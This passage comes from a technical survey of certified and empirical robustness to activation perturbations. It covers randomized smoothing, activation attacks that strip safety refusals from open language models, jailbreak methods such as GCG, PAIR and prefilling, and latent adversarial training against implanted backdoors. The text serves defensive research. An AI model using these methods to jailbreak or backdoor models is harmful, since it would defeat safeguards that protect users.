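In this worst case, the label's share of the votes after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/s). With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the label keeps at least 91 per cent of the votes under a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 63 per cent under one of length 1. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a length of 1.16.

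The formula also shows that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/s per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives any network a finite Lipschitz constant, even a transformer whose attention layers have none.

In the toy network with h = (3, 1), the true boundary is flat, so smoothing certifies the full distance to it. The first class is predicted in a noisy run if the noise reduces the margin of 2 by less than 2. The difference between two noise entries has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so p = Φ(2/(√2 · s)) = Φ(1.41/s). The radius is then s · 1.41/s = 1.41 for every noise level.

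This requires unlimited samples. With 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, s = 0.1 certifies a radius of only 0.27, because the lower bound on p is at most 0.997 even if every sample agrees. With s = 1 the radius is typically about 1.3. With s = 10 it drops to about 0.75, because the vote is nearly even and allowing for sampling error removes much of the lead.

### Limits of the certificate

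The guarantee covers the smoothed model, so whoever relies on it has to run the vote for every prediction. A much smaller change at the same point may still alter the original network's label. Suppose the activation is a single number and the network returns the wrong label only in a gap 0.001 wide, right next to h. Noise with s = 0.5 lands in the gap about 0.08 per cent of the time, so the smoothed model's certified radius is about 1.58, but a change of 0.001 or less is enough to make the original network return the wrong label.

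The noise is hard to tolerate in high dimensions. At a position with 768 numbers, the noise vector is typically about 28s long, whereas p = 0.99 certifies a radius of 2.33s. The remainder must therefore keep its label under random noise about 12 times as long as the perturbations in the guarantee. If the numbers in the activation have an RMS size of 1, certifying a radius of 10 per cent of its length at p = 0.99 requires noise longer than the activation itself. Random noise is easier to tolerate because it lies mostly outside the harmful directions, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that useful certificates for images usually require a base model trained on noisy data. By the same reasoning, a remainder would need training with noise at the chosen layer.

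Like other latent guarantees, the certificate holds for only one norm (the Euclidean) and for disturbances at only one layer (the one that receives the noise). It can also be wrong if the sample of votes was unrepresentative. For this reason, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, consider probabilistic guarantees less desirable for security-critical uses such as self-driving cars. But the risk is easy to reduce. Proving that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 unanimous votes at 95 per cent confidence and 1,375 at 99.9999 per cent. Enlarging the radius by sampling is much harder. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 2.75s, and 100,000 certify only 4.01s.

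Smoothing works best for short outputs, such as labels. If noise leaves each token of an answer unchanged with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then a 69-token answer stays unchanged less than half the time and no longer has a guaranteed majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by sorting whole outputs into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, or the commands a service robot can carry out. Different wordings of an answer then count as votes for the same class. The guarantee still requires a stable majority, which refusals may not have because random noise in activations can weaken them.

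*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes a defense that adds noise to a language model's embedding vectors and combines the noisy results while generating each token. In initial experiments, it made jailbreaks less successful while keeping the model useful, but these results don't provide a certified radius.

### Three meanings of "latent certification"

So far, the perturbation has been a change to the activations of the model under test. Researchers use similar terms when the perturbed vector belongs to a separate image generator, or when the proof bounds how far a changed input can move the features (activations, usually those near the end of an encoder). The proofs can look almost identical, but a certificate of one type does not imply the others.

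Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, also change the model's own activation, but along a curve instead of in every direction. The models they study turn an image and several captions into vectors of length 1 and pick the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Two text prompts, such as one for a gyoza and one for a triangular gyoza, define a plane in this space. The method rotates the part of the image vector that lies in the plane and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the classifier only compares similarities, the method can calculate exactly where the label changes, without noise or sampling error. In their example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77 per cent of the range and then becomes "samosa". The proof applies to the rotated vector, and experiments would have to test whether a photograph of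 a more triangular dumpling produces that vector.

### Noise in an image generator

An image generator turns a list of numbers, its latent code, into a picture. Small changes to the code produce natural-looking changes in the picture, such as a different pose. One can certify a classifier against these changes by treating the generator and classifier as one network and perturbing the code. The classifier still receives a picture as its input, so this is a guarantee about inputs.

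Yuan and colleagues do this without noise in a system called GCERT. They retrain a generator slightly so that each direction in its latent space gradually changes one property, such as whether a person's eyes are open. All the pictures between "open" and "closed" correspond to a single line segment in that space. If the generator and the classifier are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, they turn this segment into a chain of segments. A program can compute the chain exactly and check the label along it, which takes far less computation than checking a whole region. The guarantee also covers much less, because it applies only to the chosen change as the generator has learned to produce it.

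In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied randomized smoothing to a generator's code to test whether interpretable models are more robust. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those concepts to choose a label. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether predicting concepts first makes a model more or less robust.

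They compared a standard ResNet-50 image classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. One task was to recognize 200 species of birds (the CUB dataset) and the other was to sort images into ten broad classes (RIVAL-10). The test images came from generators, and they kept only images on which the two models agreed. For each image they drew 1,000 noisy codes at each of four noise levels and computed radii with 95 per cent confidence. They repeated this on five random subsets of 200 images. These are the averages for the birds:

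| Noise level s | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bottleneck | Certified radius, standard | Certified radius, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The bottleneck model had a smaller certified radius at every noise level. Accuracy is the share of votes that returned the label both models had given the clean image, with inconclusive votes counted as errors. The average radius leaves out all errors, which makes the results at the highest noise level look better than they are. If errors are counted as a radius of zero, the standard model's average is 0.084 at s = 0.10 and 0.079 at s = 0.30.

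On RIVAL-10, both models kept perfect accuracy and had a radius of about 2.46s at all four noise levels, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these results to mean that the ten classes are very easy to separate. But with 1,000 samples and their method of computing confidence bounds for ten classes, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than about 2.51s, so these radii mostly reflect the number of samples. On harder versions with five or ten additional classes, neither model had a consistent advantage.

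They also smoothed in concept space. The generator had its own layer of concepts, 15 for the birds and 18 for RIVAL-10, and the noise switched each concept to its opposite with a probability of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The certified radius is the number of concepts an adversary can switch without changing the smoothed label. For the birds it averaged less than 0.01 for both models, so almost no image had a certificate against even one switch. This is unsurprising, because switching one random concept changed the unsmoothed standard model's label 43 per cent of the time and the bottleneck model's 45 per cent. On RIVAL-10 the certificates covered about three switches for both models at the highest noise level.

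A gradient-based attack on the bird images gave a different ranking. The bottleneck model resisted attacks on the latent code better than the standard model, despite its smaller certified radii, but resisted attacks on the concepts less well. The two results are compatible because certified radii are only lower bounds. So the study doesn't show that bottlenecks are fragile in general, but it also doesn't support the idea that interpretability brings certified latent robustness.

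### Certificates on features when the input changes

A proof can also start with a changed input and limit how far the features move. This concerns the encoder f, whereas the latent guarantees above concern the remainder g. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image and average the feature vectors that the encoder produces, after scaling each to length 1. Let a be the average cosine similarity between the noisy features and the clean ones, and let S = (1 + a)/2. For any change to the image of length at most ε, they prove that the similarity between the smoothed features of the changed image and the clean features is at least

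2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/s) − 1

The inner part is the same expression as for a shifted vote, with the similarity score S in place of p. If a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the similarity stays above 0.5 when the change to the image has length up to 0.49.

Ordinary encoders tolerate noise poorly, so Xia and colleagues put a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. With s = 0.5, the two networks raised the average certified radius from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and from 0.009 to 0.363 for EVA-CLIP. For CLIP, 37 per cent of images had a certificate at radius 0.5, but no attack at that distance succeeded. At distance 2, the stronger of two attacks reduced the similarity to below 0.5 for only 2 per cent of images.

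Combining a bound on f with a latent certificate for g gives a guarantee for the whole network. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, build a classifier this way. They fine-tune an encoder so that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, and assign an image to the class whose distribution fits its features best. The Gaussian shape gives a formula for a safe distance in feature space. With only two classes of the same spread and orientation, the boundary between them is flat and the formula gives the exact distance to it, but in general the true distance may be longer. Dividing the safe distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image gives a radius for changes to the image.

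At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they report a certified accuracy of 78.2 per cent, against 60.2 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison. On ImageNet at radius 1, their method reaches 45.7 per cent. A smoothing method that first cleans the images with a diffusion model reaches 67.0 per cent, but it takes 36 minutes per image, compared with less than three for their method.

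The weak step is estimating the Lipschitz constant. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use CLEVER, which extrapolates from the gradients at sampled points and can give too low a value. Their formula in feature space is proven, but the accuracy figures for images depend on this estimate, so they are not strictly certified.

Gaussian noise has no meaning for the discrete tokens that language models read, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Earlier methods therefore certified the number of changed tokens and treated every change as equally serious. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) instead selects random subsets of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Although the noise is added to activations, the certificate covers changes to the text, and it takes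 into account both how many tokens an attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. To cover harmful suffixes of a fixed length, the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix amounts to replacing tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) similarly combines discrete and continuous noise to certify safety filters that read text and images together.

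### Random perturbations and average shifts

All these certificates hold for the worst perturbation within their limits. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, ask for less: a bound that holds with high probability when the perturbation is random. It applies to a module anywhere in the network, so the perturbed vector x can be a hidden activation. Suppose x has n numbers and each changes independently by at most c. Let γ be the Lipschitz constant of one of the module's outputs. With probability at least 1 − φ, the change in this output is smaller than ε for all of m examples, where

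ε = C + cγ√(2n · ln(2m/φ))

C is the largest value of what Zhou and colleagues call perturbation-induced bias, the average change in the output at one example over all the random perturbations. The other term covers random variation around that average.

Noise that averages to zero can still shift an output in one direction. If the input to a ReLU is 0 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the clean output is 0, but the average noisy output is 0.25, because the ReLU removes the negative half. If a module averages 10,000 such ReLUs, its Lipschitz constant is 0.01, so a perturbation of length 1 can change its output by at most 0.01. But independent noise on all 10,000 inputs has a length of about 58. The random variations almost cancel (their standard deviation is about 0.003), while the shift of 0.25 remains. If the decision threshold is 0.1, practically every noisy run gives the wrong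 label.

This can also make randomized smoothing certify the wrong label. Gaussian noise with s = 0.5 shifts the same module's output by about 0.2, so almost every noisy sample gets the wrong label and the certified radius is large.

If the number of inputs is fixed, reducing the Lipschitz constant γ lowers the limit on how much any permitted perturbation, random or chosen by an attacker, can change the output. That limit is γ times the perturbation's greatest possible length, c√n. C cannot exceed it either, so Zhou and colleagues go too far in concluding that reducing the Lipschitz constant is no remedy when C is large. In the formula above, the other term alone is always larger than this limit, so the formula never improves on the worst-case bound. Their argument works better with their second bound, C + √(Vm/φ), which replaces the Lipschitz constant with V, an upper bound on the variance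 of the output's change. For the module of 10,000 ReLUs, with one example and φ = 0.05, the variance term is about 0.014, and C makes up almost all of the total of 0.264. This second bound covers only typical random draws, so an attacker can exceed it. For example, raising all 10,000 inputs by 1 raises the output by 1.

They propose estimating the shift and subtracting it. They tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using classification tasks in which harmless changes to the prompt lowered accuracy. Changes in formatting reduced the models' accuracy by between 17 and 26 per cent on average. A correction to the output scores, fitted by linear regression, recovered 93 per cent of this loss for Qwen, 68 per cent for Olmo and 20 per cent for Llama. Accuracy on unchanged prompts dropped by 3 to 5 per cent.

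The correction also increased the number of examples with a guarantee. Zhou and colleagues count an example as certified if their bound shows that at most 10 per cent of its random variants fail. For formatting changes, the certified share rose from 9 to 56 per cent for Qwen, from 9 to 36 per cent for Olmo and from 8 to 17 per cent for Llama. Accuracy on the tested variants of certified examples was close to 100 per cent.

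## Attacks on internal representations

The tightness of an attack radius depends on the search used to find it, and gradient-based search finds much shorter harmful perturbations than random noise does.

### Following the gradient

The search needs a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For a classifier this can be the negative of the margin. For a language model it can be a measure of how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The problem is then to

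maximize loss(g(h + d)) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) states the same problem for a transformer, replacing h with the activations of all token positions at one layer.

Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to h. This gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The search takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Whenever d becomes longer than r, the search scales it back to length r.

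In the toy network with h = (3, 1), the loss is h₂ − h₁ and its gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere, so the search finds the worst perturbation and the exact radius of 1.41. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and the search can get stuck at a perturbation that is worse than those nearby but not the worst overall. Restarting from several random points makes this less likely. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller r until it fails gives the attack radius.

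Searching over text is much harder than searching over activations because tokens are discrete. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a token's embedding, but replacing the token is a large change. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ ways to fill 20 positions. Fort used both kinds of search on the same model. His text search tried every token in the vocabulary at one position, kept the best, and moved to the next, which takes about 400,000 runs of the model for eight positions. His activation search usually took 300 gradient steps.

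A search over activations can also use vectors that no text produces, so a model that is easy to attack in activation space may still be hard to attack through text. Mishra and colleagues recommend evaluating the two kinds of attack separately.

### How many tokens one activation can dictate

In 2023 Fort measured how much of a language model's output an attacker could dictate by changing activations. He picked random tokens as the prompt and other random tokens as the target, and perturbed the activations of the first few positions directly after the embedding. He then looked for the longest target that the attack could force about half the time. Its length t grew in proportion to a, the number of positions under the attacker's control:

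t = κ · f · a / N

Here f is the fraction of the numbers in each activation that the attacker may change, and N is the number of different prompts that the same perturbation must steer, each to its own target. The model-dependent constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, was 24 for Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and 128 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version. On the smaller model, placing 100 unrelated tokens between the perturbed position and the target did not weaken the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, an attacker who perturbed one position could still dictate about eight tokens.

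To compare models, Fort converted κ into an attack resistance χ, the number of bits an attacker must control to determine one bit of output. If an activation has w numbers of b bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

χ = w · b / (κ · log₂ V)

For Pythia-70M, one activation has 512 · 16 = 8,192 bits. The 24 dictated tokens carry about 15.6 bits each, or 378 in total, so the resistance is about 22. Fort describes the resistance as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That is a fair summary of the five Pythia models, but Microsoft's Phi-1 had a resistance of 49. Wider activations didn't always give more control, since the largest Pythia model had a smaller κ than the 1.4-billion-parameter one despite its wider activations.

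Part of the explanation is a counting argument. There are V^t possible continuations of t tokens, and an attacker who controls a activations can choose between at most 2^(a·w·b) settings. To be able to force any continuation, the attacker therefore needs a·w·b to be at least t · log₂ V. It follows that χ cannot be below 1, and that an attacker who controls one activation of Pythia-70M cannot force arbitrary continuations longer than about 525 tokens.

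Fort suggests that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. An image classifier may take in 150,528 numbers and choose between 1,000 classes, so regions of many classes can border each other, and a short step is often enough to cross from one to another. If a language model's target is made long enough that the output has more dimensions than the attacker controls, the attack should fail, which is consistent with the linear law.

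The main test was a comparison with text attacks. To force one output token on Pythia-70M, an attacker had to control about eight input tokens through text, but only about 1/24 of one token's activation. The activation attack was therefore about 200 times as strong per position. But an activation has about 525 times as many bits as a token, so the text attack was more efficient per bit. Its resistance, the number of input bits an attacker must control per output bit, was 8.3, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. Fort considers these values, which differ by a factor of 2.6, a close match for such a simple theory.

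The comparison covers one small model and uses two different search methods, and a better search would lower either figure. It also assumes that all 16 bits of every number matter. Fort suspects that models use fewer. If the effective precision were about six bits, the two resistances would be equal.

The result supports the view that activation attacks are stronger than input attacks mostly because the attacker controls more numbers. It doesn't show that a model resistant to one kind of attack also resists the other. It also doesn't give a robustness radius, because Fort didn't limit the size of the perturbation and left that to future work. Making a model comply with a harmful request may also take far less control than forcing it to output 24 random tokens.

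Later work found an effect of similar scale, but the constant varied between models. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) optimized a single input vector so that an otherwise unchanged model would reproduce a given text. When the text was random words, one vector could hold 139 tokens for Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's figure. It could hold 316 for Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have the same width, and 792 for Llama-3.1-8B. By Fort's formula, the three models have resistances of about 15, 6 and 5 respectively. The newer models are therefore easier to control per bit, which the paper attributes to better pre-training.

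Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99 per cent of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that this measure can be very misleading. When three Llama models generated the text without that help, from vectors that had scored about 99 per cent, they reproduced less than 1 per cent of it, because the errors were nearly always in the first two tokens. Fort's results may have the same problem, since his text defines success as a fully correct continuation but the captions of his plots describe the share of target tokens that were correct.

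A single vector can control a model's output exactly, though. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target text one token at a time and required every token to be correct. One vector still made Llama-3.1-8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens of book text without an error. Vectors that produced the same text were often far apart and nearly at right angles, so blocking one harmful direction would leave many others.

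### Perturbing one layer of a safety-trained model

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested whether perturbing the activations at one layer makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They used 12 open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. For each request, they perturbed one layer at a time by adding a vector at every generated token. Another language model judged each of the 43,200 resulting answers as safe or unsafe.

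In the main experiment the vector had a random direction. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, the revised version for the ACL conference, report these shares of unsafe answers for some of the safety-trained models:

| Model | Layers | No perturbation | Worst single layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
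| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column counts a request as broken if the attack succeeded at one or more layers. The column before it gives the rate at the layer with the most successes.

Gu and colleagues also computed a direction from a single gradient and scaled it to the same size. In this comparison, the rate at the worst layer rose from 45 to 74 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 41 to 82 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rate also varied between random directions. Three random seeds gave 42, 56 and 65 per cent for the same Llama model, so a single seed can give a rate far from the average.

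The preprint concluded that successful attacks concentrate around certain fragile layers. The ACL version instead describes the most vulnerable layer as unstable. It was layer 24 in the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 19 in the safety-trained version, and many models had several peaks in vulnerability. After Gu and colleagues trained six models to withstand the perturbations, the peak moved in all six, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the ACL version puts this model's peak before this training at layer 14 in one analysis and layer 19 in another, so some of the movement may be noise. Either way, the results give little reason to protect just one layer.

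A perturbation that broke a request at one layer usually broke the same request at many others. The effect also accumulated, and perturbations succeeded more often when answers were longer.

The claim that latent perturbations strengthen text attacks has weaker support. GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, succeeded on 20 per cent of requests to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its own, and on 86 per cent when combined with the perturbation. But the perturbation alone succeeded on 94 per cent in the main experiment on this model. Answer lengths may have differed between the two tests, but these results don't show that the attacks reinforce each other.

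### The size of the perturbations

The perturbations that Gu and colleagues add are exactly as long as the activation h itself, a relative size of 100 per cent. This suggests that they are not minor, although both versions of the study call them that. Before adding the vector, Gu and colleagues rescale it so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the entries of h. This makes the lengths equal because the squared length of any vector of w numbers is w times the sum of their squared mean and squared standard deviation.

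In the toy network, h = (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The only two-number vectors with that mean and standard deviation are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Adding (1, 3) to h gives (4, 4), a tie. The added vector has a length of 3.16, more than twice the exact radius.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to h if the mean of its entries is small compared with their standard deviation. Adding it to h then gives a vector about 41 per cent longer than h and about 45 degrees away from it. After the next normalization layer, the noise is roughly as strong as the original signal. The attack repeats this at every generated token.

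Gu and colleagues argue that the rescaling keeps the perturbation within the model's natural latent space. But it matches only two summary statistics of the added vector, so the sum can still be unlike any activation from real text. Their better argument is that the output remains readable with rescaling, whereas without it Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced strings of repeated fragments. However, readable output shows only that the model tolerates a large disturbance.

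The gradient experiment supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues take the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer and, according to their printed formula, add it to the activation. A small step in that direction would make the harmful answer less likely. With the loss on a refusal instead, a small step should weaken the refusal, but the rate at Qwen's worst layer was only 28 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the harmful-answer loss. Either the code uses the opposite sign from the formula, or the perturbation is too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

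The study therefore shows that noise as strong as the signal removes many refusals, but it doesn't show what noise at 1 or 10 per cent of that strength would do. Gu and colleagues varied the noise level in only one experiment, with 20 samples on a base model. They measured how unlikely the original answer became in that experiment, rather than how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The success of an attack can depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a vector meant to make Qwen 2.5 32B comply with harmful requests raised compliance from 1 per cent to 2 per cent at strength 4, and to 19 per cent at strength 32.

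### Counting success at any layer

The any-layer rate is higher partly because the attack gets one attempt per layer on each request. If an attack worked on 5 per cent of requests at each of 28 layers, and its successes at different layers were independent, it would work at one or more layers on 76 per cent of requests. The successes actually cluster on the same requests, so the increase is smaller, but the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still rises from 43 to 80 per cent. The any-layer rate is hard to compare between models because the attack gets 80 attempts on an 80-layer model and 28 on a 28-layer model.

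A search for the worst case can legitimately make many attempts, because one harmful perturbation disproves a robustness claim, however many harmless ones came before it. But the judge model's mistakes also accumulate over those attempts. The judge matched human labels on 79 of 100 answers. If it wrongly marked even a few per cent of safe answers as unsafe, and did so for different requests at different layers, the any-layer rate could be high without any real successes. The rate at the worst single layer is less affected, though choosing that layer on the same 100 requests also inflates it slightly.

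### What an attack must report to bound a radius

An attack puts an upper bound on the robustness radius only for the guarantee it violates. Attack papers should report the length of the perturbation d relative to the activation h, in a stated norm, and preferably the smallest length that worked for each input. A success rate at one large size shows only that the radius is below that size for the inputs on which the attack succeeded.

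The layer and the token positions matter just as much. An attack that adds a vector of length ‖h‖ to each of 50 generated tokens has a combined Euclidean length of about seven times ‖h‖. Its success doesn't put an upper bound on the perturbation size that could be guaranteed safe for a single injection, because a perturbation at only one position might have had no effect. A report of an attack should therefore state whether the size limit applies to each position or to all of them together.

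A report of an attack should also give the number of directions, layers, random starts and gradient steps. A perturbation that worked is valid regardless of these numbers, but they are needed to compare two models or defenses fairly. As a control, randomly sampling outputs from the unperturbed model for the same number of attempts would show how many apparent successes come from chance or from the judge's errors.

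Finally, evaluators have to check that the output is still coherent, because the directions that disturb a model most are not always the ones that make it comply. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) split a steering vector into a part along the directions of sharpest curvature and a remainder. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the sharp part alone produced full compliance with only 2 per cent of harmful requests, the same as no steering, and incoherent partial answers to another 40 per cent. The remainder produced full compliance with 66 per cent. An attack that only maximizes the change in the output could easily find the sharp directions and lead evaluators to count incoherent output as unsafe behaviour.

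Gu and colleagues guard against this by telling their judge to count nonsensical answers as safe. Testing the model's other abilities also helps. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one of their optimized vectors before the text of a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62 to 41 per cent. On a test that required written answers, the model gave no valid answers with optimized vectors, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

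## Training models against perturbed activations

Developers can also use gradient search to train a model. In latent adversarial training (LAT), an optimizer perturbs the activations to make the model fail, and the developer updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite the perturbation. LAT doesn't produce a certified radius, but it needs no proof about the network, so it works on language models for which the available certificates are too loose to be useful.

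### The training loop

LAT places one optimization problem inside another. The developer looks for the weights that minimize

average over all examples of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of loss(g(f(x) + d), y) ]

where y is the desired output for the input x. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective but adds d to x. In practice, each round of LAT has four steps:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the encoder f to get the activations h.
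2. Hold the weights fixed and take several gradient steps to find a harmful d within the limit r.
3. Hold d fixed and update the weights to lower the loss at h + d.
4. Train on ordinary inputs without a perturbation, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

In the toy network with h = (3, 1) and the usual classification loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the unperturbed margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If r = 1, the search finds d = (−0.71, 0.71), which cuts the margin to 0.59 and raises the loss to 0.44. The loss is also three times as steep there, so training pushes the margin up harder than it would on the clean activation.

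The formula describes untargeted LAT, in which the search moves the model away from the desired output. This requires no example of the failure. For a language model, however, the easiest way to make a refusal unlikely may be to make the text incoherent, and the model then gets little practice at resisting a fluent harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore used targeted LAT, which searches for the perturbation that makes a specific unwanted answer likely. For refusals, each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The two losses are

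attack loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

defense loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

The search changes the perturbation d to minimize the attack loss. The weight update then minimizes the defense loss with d still applied. The two losses are not exact opposites, so targeted LAT is only loosely a min-max problem.

For the fourth step, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to preserve ordinary performance either by fine-tuning on harmless conversations or by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on those conversations have moved from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better.

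Researchers choose the layers and the limit r by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed one early layer in each language model, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They also clipped the perturbed values to the range of the unperturbed batch. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own Euclidean limit. They perturbed only the token positions of the prompt, because the search and the weight update use different answers. Both groups tried several values of r, and Casper and colleagues say that r is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

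If r is fixed, training can also lower the loss under attack just by increasing the norm of the activations. When comparing layers, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by setting r to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch.

### Failures that developers did not foresee

Researchers had applied LAT to image classifiers since at least 2018, mostly to make them resist small pixel changes. Singh and colleagues turned to it in 2019 after finding that classifiers trained against such changes were still vulnerable to perturbations in their hidden layers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues hoped LAT would prevent failures nobody had foreseen, because hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than inputs do.

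To test this, they implanted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in three kinds of model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, which contained no triggers, using adversarial training, untargeted LAT, or random latent perturbations of the same length as LAT's. For text, adversarial training meant perturbing the embeddings.

The results were strongest for images. Casper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier with eight backdoors for one more pass over the ImageNet training set, varying the size of the perturbations. They plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack, and LAT produced all the best trade-offs. Measured by the area under each method's curve of best trade-offs, LAT's improvement was 68 per cent greater than adversarial training's, both against 18 unfamiliar attacks and against backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors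 triggered by natural features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5 per cent. Adversarial training on pixels made most versions of the model more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

In this experiment, the perturbation came after the last residual block, where only an averaging step and a linear layer remain. With two classes and no clipping, the worst perturbation at that point lowers the margin by r times a factor that depends only on the weights. In that case, LAT amounts to requiring a larger margin, much like the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The image result is therefore weak evidence that LAT finds and disables hidden failure mechanisms deep in the network.

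LAT's advantage was much smaller for language. For a classifier that flags descriptions of injuries, LAT's improvement was about 1 per cent greater than embedding-space training's, both for attacks written by people and for backdoors. For Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space training when the model was fine-tuned on one dataset, and worse when it was fine-tuned on another. In some configurations, all three methods, including LAT, made a backdoor more entrenched.

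Calling these failures unforeseen is also questionable, because Casper and colleagues chose the layer for its performance on both clean data and attacks. For the text classifier, they compared layers on the same human-written attacks that they used to evaluate the method. A developer who doesn't know what the attacks will be cannot choose the layer this way. The best layers might still work well against other attacks, but the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

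### How much LAT adds against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues gave up some of that generality to get stronger results. They searched for perturbations that produced a chosen kind of behavior, then tested whether the trained model resisted attacks it had not seen in training. Their harmful requests came from Mistral-7B, the harmful answers from Zephyr-7B and the refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat.

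They built the defense in three stages. The first is refusal training alone, which teaches the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The second adds adversarial perturbations to the token embeddings, and the third adds targeted LAT at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They also compared these versions with R2D2, which trains the model against jailbreak text found by GCG, an automated search method.

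The finished models were tested against five attacks. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, prefilling starts the model's answer with compliant words, and AutoPrompt and GCG search for adversarial tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and then adds GCG. The table gives the share of successful attacks, according to the automated grader StrongReject, and scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and MT-Bench (a test of conversational answers). The figures for trained models are averages over three random seeds.

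| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 17.7% | 27.7% | 8.2% | 16.8% | 20.8% | 46.4% | 0.63 |
| Refusal training | 12.2% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| Refusal + embedding | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 44.8% | 0.62 |
| Refusal + embedding + LAT | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0.59 |
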